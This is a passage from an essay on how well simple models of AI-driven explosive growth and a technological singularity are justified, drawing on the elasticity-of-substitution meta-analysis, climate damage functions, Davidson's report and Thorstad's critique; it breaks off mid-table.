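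Lifland had already released an updated model on 8 June, shortly before the critique appeared. titotal thought it answered some of the objections but not most of them. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, in which one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. At a value of 1, the horizon grows exponentially with the computing power effectively used for training. Users can therefore change the disputed assumption and see the result. This is a clear improvement, though changing the parameter can only produce curves from one family.

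### When does agreement between models count?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what a robust result proves. The biologist Richard Levins started this debate with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a complicated system makes false simplifying assumptions, so Levins recommended building several models with different ones. If the models agree, their shared result probably doesn't depend on any one false assumption.

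Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended a more careful version for economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). Some assumptions in a model describe the cause the economist wants to study. Others, such as a convenient functional form, only make the mathematics manageable. If the result still holds when the economist replaces the convenient assumptions, there is more reason to think it follows from the proposed cause. They did not claim that this replaces data, which the economist still needs to show that the cause operates in the world.

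Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova were more sceptical in *Buyer Beware* (2011). They pointed out that economists rarely replace all the convenient assumptions, and a result that survives five replacements may fail on the sixth. Models in the same tradition also tend to share assumptions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. They argued that robustness is a good way to find hypotheses about causes but does not confirm them.

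Erdil and Besiroglu state that all three of their arguments for explosive growth rest on AI being a substitute for human labour that people can accumulate by investing. The arguments share this proposed cause but use different saving rates, exponents and sources of technology, which is the kind of variation that Kuorikoski and colleagues recommend. Their agreement is decent evidence that growth would become much faster if people could buy AI workers as they buy machines, at a moderate price. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their survey, likewise call it a robust result that fully automating production, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would have a dramatic effect on growth. Every model assumes that AI will become such a substitute, so the agreement between them is not evidence that it will.

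Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a good example of the sceptics' point about shared assumptions. Standard growth models let any number of researchers work usefully at the same time, and each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test one improvement before they could work on the next.

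In Trammell's model, useful research therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to divide and combine their work. Jones's equation can show the effect. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to technology, A, but that only A^p of them can work usefully at once. The growth exponent is then

r = 1 + λp − β.

With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the singularity comes after 20 years if p is 1, as in the standard model. If p is 0.75, it comes after 40 years. If p is 0.5, technology grows exponentially and there is no singularity. Varying λ and β in the standard equation would not reveal this effect of p, and past growth rates would not help much either. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than coordination, so history offers little evidence about what happens when there are too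 many researchers to coordinate.

He does not conclude that an explosion is unlikely. AI researchers can share code and results instantly, so far more of them may be able to work together than people could, and AI might also speed up research by becoming more intelligent. He proposes to measure the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing at what group size additional agents mostly repeat work.

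The models also overlap in the people involved and the data used. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek commented on Erdil and Besiroglu's paper before writing their own 2026 model with two coauthors. Several of the models take their value of λ/β from Bloom and colleagues, so an error in that estimate would affect all of those models.

The model with AI workers contains no research, so neither Trammell's limit nor a mistake about λ/β can affect it. Its weak point is the price of an AI worker, which does not appear in the condition α + λ/β > 1. Agreement between two models that could fail for different reasons is stronger evidence than agreement among many variants of one model. But these two agree only that growth would be faster. In the model with AI workers, growth rises to a new steady rate, while in the research loop it keeps accelerating to a singularity. The research loop no longer supports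 that stronger conclusion if Trammell's limit is tight enough.

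## What would a full justification require when one number stands for a whole literature?

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they borrow the same number. A borrowed number can also be hard to check, because one symbol may stand for a large body of research. One example is σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. When machines become cheaper relative to workers, firms may buy more machines, redesign their products or move production abroad. Economists call σ a reduced-form parameter because it combines the net effect of all these decisions into one value.

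A short paper usually supports a reduced-form parameter with a citation or two, but for σ that proves very little. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 published estimates from 121 studies and concluded that a modeller could find some evidence for any value between 0 and 1.5. The studies span six decades and more than 100 countries, and some compare countries while others compare industries or firms. A model at the US Federal Reserve sets σ to 0.5, while one at the Bank of Finland sets it to 0.85. In the Federal Reserve's model, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 doubles the effect of interest rates on inflation.

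To defend such a number fully, the modeller, or somebody whose work the modeller can cite, would have to:

1. define the quantity exactly as the model uses it;
2. gather the relevant studies by a rule that others could repeat;
3. correct for selective publication and weak methods;
4. ask whether the estimates apply to the new setting;
5. keep together values that depend on one another;
6. carry the remaining uncertainty through to the conclusion;
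7. say which findings would change the conclusion.

A full justification is far too much work for a paragraph in a paper about something else. Gechert and colleagues spent seven months just recording the estimates and how each study obtained them. But for σ, a modeller can now cite their work and concentrate on the parts they could not do.

### Which elasticity, and from which studies?

σ measures how strongly firms respond to a change in the relative cost of capital and labour, but this definition leaves open the time horizon and the treatment of depreciation. Firms respond less within a year than over decades, because a factory designed for a hundred workers cannot replace half of them overnight. Other things being equal, explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. A modeller who expects machines to multiply within a few years may therefore need a lower σ than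 one who studies a century of growth. Estimates are also about 0.4 lower when economists subtract depreciation from output and capital.

Gechert and colleagues examined the first 500 results of a Google Scholar search, followed up references and citations, and stopped searching on 1 August 2018. They included only published studies with a comparable elasticity and enough information to calculate its standard error. A fixed rule like this prevents a modeller from picking favourable studies, but it cannot undo the selection that authors and journals have already made.

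Weighting each study equally gives an average estimate of 0.9, which is close enough to 1 to look like good support for the Cobb-Douglas function. Most economists use that function anyway because it is convenient.

### How publication bias raises the average

Suppose that the true value of σ is 0.5 and that many economists estimate it from poor data, with a standard error of 0.5. If journals printed every result, the average published estimate would be 0.5. But about one estimate in six would be negative. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so an economist who found one would probably try a different method. Without the negative estimates, the average rises to 0.64. If journals print only positive estimates that differ from zero at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it rises to 1.25. With a standard error of 0.1, nearly every estimate would be positive and significant, and the average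 would stay at about 0.5.

An economist who discards a negative estimate may be acting sensibly. But nobody can recognise an estimate that is too high by the same amount, so the high estimates stay in the literature and pull the average up.

The example also suggests how to detect the bias, since only imprecise estimates should be much too high. Gechert and colleagues fit the line

estimate = σ₀ + γ × standard error.

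Here σ₀ is the value to expect from a perfectly precise study, and γ measures the bias. They estimate σ₀ at 0.49 and γ at 0.88, so a study with a standard error of 0.1 typically reports about 0.58, and one with a standard error of 0.5 about 0.93.

Some methods might produce both larger standard errors and larger estimates for reasons unrelated to publication. To check this, they replaced each standard error with the value predicted from the study's sample size, which lowered σ₀ to 0.28. Most of their other corrections give values between 0.42 and 0.55. They also found 30 results just above the threshold for statistical significance and 9 just below it, where chance alone should put about equal numbers on each side.

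The Cobb-Douglas convention may create some of its own support. Estimates just compatible with σ = 1 are more common than estimates just low enough to contradict it, although this comparison uses only about ten estimates. Studies that report higher elasticities are also cited more. A modeller who takes σ from a well-known study is therefore likely to get too high a value.

### From 0.5 to 0.3

Correcting for publication bias lowers the average from 0.9 to about 0.5. The figure of 0.3, which Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) also give in the journal version, requires two further judgements about method.

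The first is to prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries. Countries with high wages often also have better technology and higher prices, which can make σ look larger than it is. The second is to use information about the cost of capital. A firm that maximises profit hires workers and buys machines until the last of each adds only as much as it costs, so economists can estimate σ from responses to wages, to the cost of capital, or to both. Estimates from the cost of capital average 0.4, about half the average from wages.

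Gechert and colleagues recorded 71 features of the studies, such as the type of data and the form of the equation, and used 50 of them in their main analysis. Those 50 can be combined in 2^50 ways, and trying every combination on a laptop would have taken decades. They instead used an algorithm to search for the combinations that best explained the estimates, and gave those the most weight. They then calculated the estimate they would expect from an ideal study, with a large sample, recent data and their preferred methods. The result was again 0.3, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.60. For an ideal study that compared countries, it was 0.50.

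The preference for estimates based on the cost of capital is questionable, because this cost depends on taxes, interest rates and depreciation, and economists can measure it only roughly. Random errors in a measured price make firms seem less responsive to it. If half the recorded variation in the cost of capital were error, a true σ of 0.6 would look like 0.3. Averaging many studies does not remove a bias they share, and Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-analysis can solve only problems that at least one earlier study has solved. A value of about 0.5 is therefore easier to defend than 0.3. Both values are far below 1, so the paper's conclusion that the evidence rejects Cobb-Douglas does not depend on which one is used.

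### What the correction does to a growth model

Take the constant-elasticity production function with fixed technology. Let capital and labour both start at 1 and give capital a weight of 1/3, so that output also starts at 1. If labour stays at 1 and σ is below 1, unlimited capital raises output to at most

(3/2)^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Output with 10 times the capital | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited capital |
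|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 2.02 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

With the uncorrected average, σ = 0.9, adding capital alone could eventually raise output 38-fold. With σ = 0.3 it could raise output by at most 19 per cent, and ten times as much capital would achieve nearly all of that. The correction matters much less for smaller increases in capital. Doubling capital would raise output by about 25 per cent at σ = 0.9 and 14 per cent at σ = 0.3.

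The result should reflect the uncertainty about σ. The interval from −0.01 to 0.60 means that unlimited capital could raise output by anything from nothing to 84 per cent. Using only the average σ can be very misleading, because the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that σ is 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.9. The average σ is 0.36, which gives a ceiling of 1.26. But the average of the two ceilings is 4.9, almost entirely because of the less likely value. If there is any chance that σ is 1 or more, the average ceiling is infinite. It is better to report how likely different outcomes are.

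As with λ and β, values that came from the same data also belong together. Estimates of σ depend on what the economist assumes about technology. If technology makes labour more effective by b per cent a year and leaves capital as effective as before, then

growth of capital per worker = σx + (1−σ)b,

where x is the growth of wages relative to the cost of capital. Suppose that x is 3 per cent and capital per worker grows by 2 per cent. With b = 0, σ must be 2/3. With b = 1.5 per cent, σ must be 1/3. Either pair fits the data. A modeller who takes σ = 2/3 from one study and b = 1.5 per cent from another would predict growth of 2.5 per cent, which neither study observed. Across the whole literature, Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technology have little systematic effect on σ, but that does not make it safe to mix values from two particular studies.

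Finally, the modeller can say which findings would change the conclusion, so that readers can check new estimates against them. Unlimited capital could double output only if σ were at least 0.63, and could raise it tenfold only if σ were at least 0.85. If σ were 1, capital could raise output without limit.

### Do estimates for past machines apply to AI?

All of these studies describe machines that needed people to run them, so they seem to be poor evidence about AI that could do a person's whole job. But the difficulty is more with what the modeller counts as capital than with the value of σ.

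If AI systems count as capital and σ stays at 0.3, they can raise output by at most 19 per cent. But if AI systems can do everything that workers do, a modeller could count them as labour instead, so that L is the number of people plus AI workers. If σ between labour and other capital is still 0.3, ten times as many workers and ten times as much other capital would raise output tenfold. People can keep increasing both, so the ceiling disappears, even though the measured elasticity has not changed. If only the AI workers multiplied and other capital stayed fixed, output could rise by at most 60 per cent, because with a low σ they would also need plenty of buildings, vehicles and tools.

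A modeller who counts AI as labour must also defend a value for the elasticity of substitution between AI and human workers. Estimates for different groups of people give a rough comparison. In *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor*, Kantova, Havranek and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,091 estimates from 41 studies. The uncorrected average is about 13, and correcting for publication bias raises it to about 22. Their preferred estimate is 17. If the number of immigrants grew by 10 per cent relative to natives, immigrants' wages relative to natives' would fall by about 0.8 per cent at an elasticity of 13 and 0.6 per cent at 17.

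In this case publication bias made the elasticity, σ, look too low. This is probably because economists estimate the effect on relative wages, 1/σ, so a preference for large effects favours small values of σ. A modeller therefore cannot correct for publication bias by automatically lowering every borrowed estimate.

The elasticity of 17 between immigrants and natives is nearly sixty times as high as 0.3, but both groups are human, with much the same range of abilities. AI could be excellent at some parts of a job and useless at others. People with different training are harder to interchange than immigrants and natives. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, found that estimates for skilled and unskilled workers vary with the country, the functional form and the method. None of these figures was estimated for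 AI. They show only that the elasticity depends greatly on how similar the two inputs are.

Another approach is to keep AI as capital and assume it will raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, above 1. Past data give little reason to expect this soon. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates have risen by about 0.004 a year, and at that rate σ would take about 175 years to go from 0.3 to 1. AI could break this trend, but the argument would then depend on evidence about AI. Economists could study how many people firms employ for particular kinds of work as AI becomes cheaper, much as Whitfill and Wu did for researchers and computing power. Such evidence would first cover the tasks AI can already do, which are probably the ones where it replaces people most easily.

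### The dispute over climate damage

Economists who study climate change have had a long argument about a function that condenses an even wider literature. Their integrated assessment models combine a growth model with a simple account of the climate. Governments use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A damage function gives the share of output that warming destroys. In the DICE model, developed by William Nordhaus, the share of output that remains after warming of T degrees is

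1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²).

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called most damage functions "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". He argued that economic theory does not determine the function's shape, and that modellers choose the coefficients π₁ and π₂ so that the losses at 2 to 4 degrees of warming match common opinion. Nordhaus had justified his figures by citing a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which put losses at 1 to 5 per cent of output for 4 degrees. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several integrated assessment models. A modeller who treated the models and the IPCC report as separate evidence would count the same guesses twice.

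Pindyck also doubted that warming affects only the level of output. Studies of more than a hundred countries over about fifty years suggest that high temperatures reduce its growth rate. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent a year, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points leaves output about 2 per cent lower after 20 years, the same as a single permanent loss of 2 per cent, but 9 per cent lower after a century. He accepted that detailed studies of farming and mortality were improving knowledge of particular effects. But their data cover small changes in weather over short periods, and nobody has observed an economy for decades after 5 degrees of warming.

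The next table shows why this matters. The first column uses Nordhaus's form with π₁ = 0. The second uses a form by the economist Martin Weitzman, e^(−βT²). The third adds the term 0.000005T⁶ to the bracket in Nordhaus's form, purely for illustration. The first two give a loss of exactly 3 per cent of output at 3 degrees.

| Warming | Loss in Nordhaus's form | In Weitzman's form | With the extra term |
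|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 5°C | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14% |
| 7°C | 14% | 15% | 43% |

All three are practically the same up to 3 degrees. At 7 degrees only the first two still agree, so a modeller who compared just those two might call the result robust. They agree because both depend on the square of the temperature, and Pindyck found no theoretical or empirical support for that choice. The extra term has no support either, but the evidence for small amounts of warming could hardly rule it out.

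Pindyck's discussion of the climate itself also bears on models with feedback. In a simple model, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by λ₀/(1−f) degrees, where λ₀ (unrelated to Jones's λ) is the warming without feedback and f is the feedback's strength. If λ₀ is 1, raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a degree, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five degrees. Research can therefore narrow the range of f and still leave a huge range of possible warming. The same problem arises when the growth exponent r is close to 1.

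John Weyant defended the models in 2017. He blamed the uncertainty mainly on gaps in scientific and economic knowledge rather than on the models themselves, and urged modellers to report it better. His defence is a fair answer to anyone who thinks dropping the models would remove the uncertainty, but a weaker answer to Pindyck's complaint that the models give a false impression of precision. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes Pindyck's later argument that drawing parameters at random cannot deal with this uncertainty, because nobody knows the right equations either. Pindyck thought a simple sensitivity analysis would be more informative.

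According to an article from the Cato Institute, Nordhaus and his colleagues built the damage function in DICE by adding up estimates for particular sectors and regions, rather than by fitting it to past records of temperature and output. Calling DICE "completely made up" therefore goes too far, because there was research behind the losses at low levels of warming. But the total also depended on what the modellers did about sectors that nobody had studied.

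Later economists treated the estimates of total damage as data and fitted a curve to them. This improves on a single citation and makes the choice of evidence easier to check, but the curve can only be as good as the estimates, and it cannot make up for observations that the original studies lacked. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner found that earlier surveys had included duplicate estimates and left out important differences in method, which made damage appear to rise too slowly with temperature. Their preferred curve raised the social cost of carbon in DICE three- to fourfold. The size of the increase depended greatly on how they treated speculative estimates for more than 4 degrees of warming.

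Pindyck proposed replacing the models with rough estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, within a range that many economists and climate scientists would find plausible. This would at least make it clear that the estimates rest on judgement. But the experts would have to draw on the same incomplete research, and readers could find it harder to see why the experts disagreed.

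### Davidson's 2021 report

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy is one of the most thorough defences of explosive growth. In it, he examines whether world output will grow by more than 30 per cent in a year by 2100. The main report is about 30 pages long, and the appendices cover objections, knife-edge assumptions, the conditions for accelerating growth in many models, and the reasoning behind his probabilities. Roodman, Garfinkel, Growiec, Trammell and Korinek reviewed drafts in depth, and Charles Jones commented. Several reviewers had built or criticised models that Davidson discusses, and Roodman and Garfinkel disagreed with each other about what history shows.

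Davidson looked for serious alternatives to his own view. For example, he examined a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto that produces steady growth without a knife-edge assumption. Research in this model has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But profits attract new firms, which spread research over an increasing number of products, and growth settles at a steady rate. Davidson objected that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. He still thought a similar process might exist, and slightly raised his estimate of the chance that steady growth would continue.

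Models fitted to the very long run, such as Roodman's, imply much faster growth today than the actual rate. Davidson therefore built a version that starts from the actual rate and keeps the mechanism that makes growth accelerate. This version delays explosive growth by about 40 years, and he gave it more weight than the original.

His main probability is much less well supported. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which multiply to more than 10 per cent. An appendix gives his actual estimate as about 30 per cent. The figures are compatible because 10 per cent is only a minimum, but a reader who sees only the minimum could easily think he considered explosive growth much less likely than he did.

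The sources for the first factor disagree. A survey of AI researchers implied a chance of about 30 or 60 per cent that AI could automate all work by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. A model of computing power by a colleague of Davidson's gave about 70 per cent for human-level AI by the same year, and Davidson's own earlier study of historical analogies gave about 15 per cent. If the second factor is one third, a first factor of 15 to 70 per cent gives a 5 to 23 per cent chance of explosive growth. Davidson later mentioned in an online discussion that reviewers of the earlier study thought its figures too precise.

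The second factor depends mostly on judgement. Davidson lists possible bottlenecks, including regulation, the extraction and transport of materials, and experiments that take time. He weighs these against the large rewards for removing a bottleneck and against past growth of about 10 per cent a year in China and 30 per cent in some businesses. He puts the chance that a bottleneck would prevent growth of 30 per cent at less than half, but admits to having "spent very little time thinking about this issue". Bottlenecks are therefore the part of the argument the report examines least thoroughly, although they matter most once its models predict an explosion.

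In many of Davidson's models, growth explodes if AI raises σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, above 1. Treating this as a condition is honest, because past data cannot show what AI will do, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the assumption that such AI will exist. The corrected estimates make the required change look larger, because σ would have to rise from perhaps 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.9. They also affect one of the tests Davidson used to judge how soon an explosion might come. Nordhaus found σ close to 1 and called the result ambiguous, but with a value of 0.5 it would have been clearly negative.

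Publishing the reviews lets readers see how much disagreement remained. Davidson acknowledged that two reviewers gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did, and he answered them without adopting their figures. One of them, Benjamin Jones, a coauthor of the paper by Aghion and colleagues that Davidson uses to analyse automation, praised the report for considering a wide range of views. The experts in a survey of long-run growth forecasts were even further from Davidson. All of them thought it 90 per cent likely that average growth per person up to 2100 would stay below 5 per cent a year. Davidson gave reasons to discount this result: the participants did not specialise in such forecasts, and the survey showed them growth data only from 1900 onwards and did not mention AI. These are good reasons to be cautious about the survey, but they do not show that better information would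 have brought the experts close to his estimate.

Later work has changed some of these judgements but has not replaced them with measurements. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at about 50 per cent if AI can do nearly all human work, compared with Davidson's figure of more than a third. They too left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, which physical bottlenecks would matter, how quickly automation would spread and what superhuman abilities would be worth. Davidson has also changed his view of the conditions. In 2021 he thought explosive growth would require much faster automation across a very wide range of tasks. In his 2026 model with Halperin and others, complete automation of software research is enough if AI also automates 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. This newer condition depends heavily on how fast progress in software and chips responds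 to research, so evidence on those returns now matters more to his argument.

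## How much justification does a simple model owe?

Building a simple model would be impractical if every number had to be studied as closely as economists have studied the elasticity of substitution. Most uses of a model require less. A modeller needs much weaker support for the numbers to show that something could happen than to predict when it will happen.

### Four uses of a model

A single consistent counterexample refutes the claim that runaway growth is impossible because new ideas keep getting harder to find. One such example is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, with fixed hardware and AI doing all the research. After ten doublings of technology, each further 1 per cent of progress takes 32 times as much research, but the AI workforce is 1,024 times as large, so progress is 32 times as fast. These values need no supporting evidence, because the claim was that no values would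 work. The equation needs only to be consistent and to include the obstacle in question. However, the example shows only that this obstacle is not enough by itself to rule out runaway growth, and it doesn't indicate how likely a singularity is.

Finding the condition that a result depends on also leaves the values open, but the equation then needs more justification. The ratio λ/β is the right thing to measure only if the equation includes everything that could move the threshold, and Trammell's limit on parallel research shows how easily something can be missing. Luk (2025), in *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, slides on an early version of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, separates the question of how self-improving AI changes the condition for a singularity from the question of whether current estimates of research productivity point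 towards one, so a reader can accept the mathematics and still doubt the estimates.

To explain a mechanism, a modeller has to show that the process in the equations actually operates and is strong enough to matter. The symbols must stand for identifiable things, and their values should be roughly right. If AI speeds up 60 per cent of research work without limit and the rest continues at its old speed, research becomes 2.5 times as fast. The explanation hardly changes if the share is 65 per cent, which makes research 2.9 times as fast, but it does change if the share is 99 per cent, which makes research 100 times as fast.

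A forecast of a size or a date requires justifying nearly everything in the model, including the form of the equation over the whole range, the starting values, the delays, and the point at which growth stops. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that AI could raise economic growth towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which it puts at 20 to 30 per cent a year. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, would give 41 per cent a year. Either figure supports the claim that growth could become much faster, but only the second is above the 30 per cent threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu use to define explosive growth.

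Much of the argument about arbitrary numbers arises because people switch between these uses of a model without saying so. Hanson's defence of simplified models as a means to understanding works well when a model is used to explore possibilities, conditions or mechanisms, but it doesn't justify using one to predict a date.

### How economists defend unrealistic models

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman held that a theory should be judged by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, however unrealistic its assumptions look. For example, an observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by supposing that he works out the geometry with complicated formulas, even though he doesn't. On this view, a modeller need not show that research really follows a power law.

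The defence depends on a record of successful predictions. Someone who had never seen the player take a shot would have little reason to trust the formulas, and nobody has yet seen an economy in which AI does all the research. But a singularity model can still make predictions about the years before that happens. Ord sets a similar standard when he writes that supporters of hyperbolic growth claim only that it fits some substantial part of AI's progress better than equally simple alternatives, such as exponentials. He adds that a successful model should also explain why progress is so fast, which is more than Friedman required.

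*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test that researchers could run before any singularity. They would estimate the growth exponent at present levels by plotting the logarithm of the speed of progress against the logarithm of capability over a recent period and measuring the slope. At the usual 5 per cent level, they would conclude that the exponent exceeds 1 only if the estimate is more than 1.64 standard errors above 1. An estimate of 1.2 therefore passes if the standard error is 0.1 but fails if it is 0.15. A pass would support the explosive equation over that period, but would not show whether it holds at higher levels of capability. To rule a singularity out, the paper also requires an upper bound on the speed of progress at those higher levels, which recent data cannot supply.

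The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian gave a different defence in *Economic Models* (1978). They distinguished approximations, which are meant to be close to the truth, from caricatures, which deliberately exaggerate one feature of an economy to make its effects easy to see. Inaccurate numbers are no objection to a caricature, but nobody should use a caricature of growth to predict when a singularity will happen. Gibbard and Varian also thought that a caricature's conclusion should still hold when the details of the exaggeration change.

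A simple model exaggerates some features of its subject, and it is hard to know which ones deserve exaggerating when the event has not happened. A model in which research speed doubles whenever the number of AI researchers doubles exaggerates feedback. A model in which researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions exaggerates bottlenecks. Both draw attention to something real, but neither can be compared with a singularity until one happens. Until then, a modeller who publishes only one such model gives readers a poor idea of the subject.

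In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden described a model as an imaginary world that resembles the real one. One of his main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of people live on a grid and each person moves if too few neighbours belong to their own group. Sharp segregation can appear even though everyone would be happy in a mixed neighbourhood. Sugden argued that people can reason from this simplified, imaginary city to real ones much as they reason from cities they know to one they have not visited. The inference is stronger when the imaginary world is more credible, meaning that its assumptions fit together and agree with what people know about how the real world works.

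On Sugden's account, a model supports fewer kinds of inference when the outcome lies in the future. If a city is already segregated, an economist can use Schelling's model to explain the segregation, or to infer that mild preferences may be at work. Both inferences start from an observed outcome. A model of a singularity can only be used for prediction, where it gives a reason to expect the effect if the cause operates in the real world. But the cause, AI that does all the research, does not fully operate yet either. The credibility of the assumptions therefore matters more than it does for segregation, and readers differ about what is credible in a situation that nobody has experienced. It helps to judge the assumptions before looking at their implications.

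In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer used "mathiness" for writing that looks like mathematical theory but whose terms change meaning between the algebra and the prose. When Solow wrote K for capital in 1956, the letter stood for machines and buildings that statisticians could count. Romer contrasted this with a newer model with an input called "location", although nothing in the equations tied the input to what economists normally mean by the word.

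Romer was asking for clarity about what each symbol means, not for more realistic assumptions, and even a very unrealistic model can be clear. Singularity models often fail to make clear what "intelligence" means. If a modeller's equation describes only an efficiency explosion, writing about machines of unlimited intelligence adds a claim that the equation does not contain. A clear definition is also the easiest kind of justification to give, since it requires no data, and all four uses need it.

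### Thorstad's case against strong growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the most careful philosophical case that singularity models lack support. He attacks a strong hypothesis, in which AI systems improve themselves and their general intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds that of people by several orders of magnitude. He sets aside weaker claims about economic growth. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, so his case has to rest on what happens to growth after that.

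Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, and so needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's components can be sped up and the rest cannot, it becomes at most ten times as fast.
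- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains.

These put the burden of proof on advocates of a singularity, who in his view have not met it. He does not claim that they make a singularity impossible.

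The last reason depends on the choice of measure, since chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invited advocates to produce a measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, has risen exponentially, though it has its own problems. His better point is about transistors. The number on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who equates intelligence with hardware must say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent, and then explain what that means. This objection applies Romer's complaint about words and symbols to AI.

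Thorstad then examines two arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing, somewhat more capable than an average person, helped to create the computer, while an average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one observation from the beginning of a field, when discoveries were easiest, cannot support a claim about many rounds of improvement. He is right, and the objection applies equally to local evidence for slow growth.

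The other argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity had doubled every 18 months under constant effort, which means that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the level of intelligence. If human effort stays constant and the AI at first contributes as much again, with its contribution rising in proportion to I, then

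dI/dt = k(1 + I)I.

If intelligence starts at I = 1, it doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad quotes these figures to show how strong the assumption is.

Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since doubling the density of chips came to need 18 times as much research. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, so Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth. The premise is correct, but he confuses the effort needed for each *doubling*, which rose 18-fold, with recalcitrance, which he defines as the effort needed for each *unit*. Density doubled about 22 times over the period, so a doubling late in the period added about four million times as many units as one at the start. The effort for each unit therefore fell by a factor of more than 200,000.

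In Bostrom's equation, this correction replaces the last I with I^0.81. The singularity then comes after about 23 months instead of 18. If intelligence were proportional to chip density, rising research effort would hardly affect Bostrom's result.

Thorstad's doubt about that proportionality is much more damaging. If the AI's research effort rises only with the logarithm of chip density, growth speeds up until density is about 70 times its starting level and then slows, with no singularity. The crucial unknown is how much useful research a given amount of extra hardware produces. For chips, the threshold for a singularity is low, at about a 14 per cent increase in research effort per doubling of density, but Bostrom gave no evidence that the increase would exceed it.

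In an online discussion of his paper, Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, because an advocate can "just strengthen your growth assumptions proportionally". This is true of models in general, and a modeller who can always save the conclusion by raising another number has not shown much. Within a particular model, though, such adjustments are limited. In Jones's equation, λ cannot exceed 1, so no permitted value can offset the β of 3.1 estimated from US productivity. The advocate would have to add another source of feedback, such as reinvested output, and readers could then ask for evidence about that.

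### The reply and its growth model

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson and a coauthor, defends the hypothesis by separating a weak version from a strong one and arguing that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and has much better arguments for it. It also offers evidence and a growth model to support strong growth. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

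A paper can reasonably fall back on a weaker claim, but that changes which numbers it has to justify. Suppose the efficiency of AI software triples every year while people do the research, and automating the research at first makes progress several times as fast. If the growth exponent r is below 1, progress then slows. The table shows how many years of progress at the old rate would still happen in the first year after automation.

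| Initial speed-up | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
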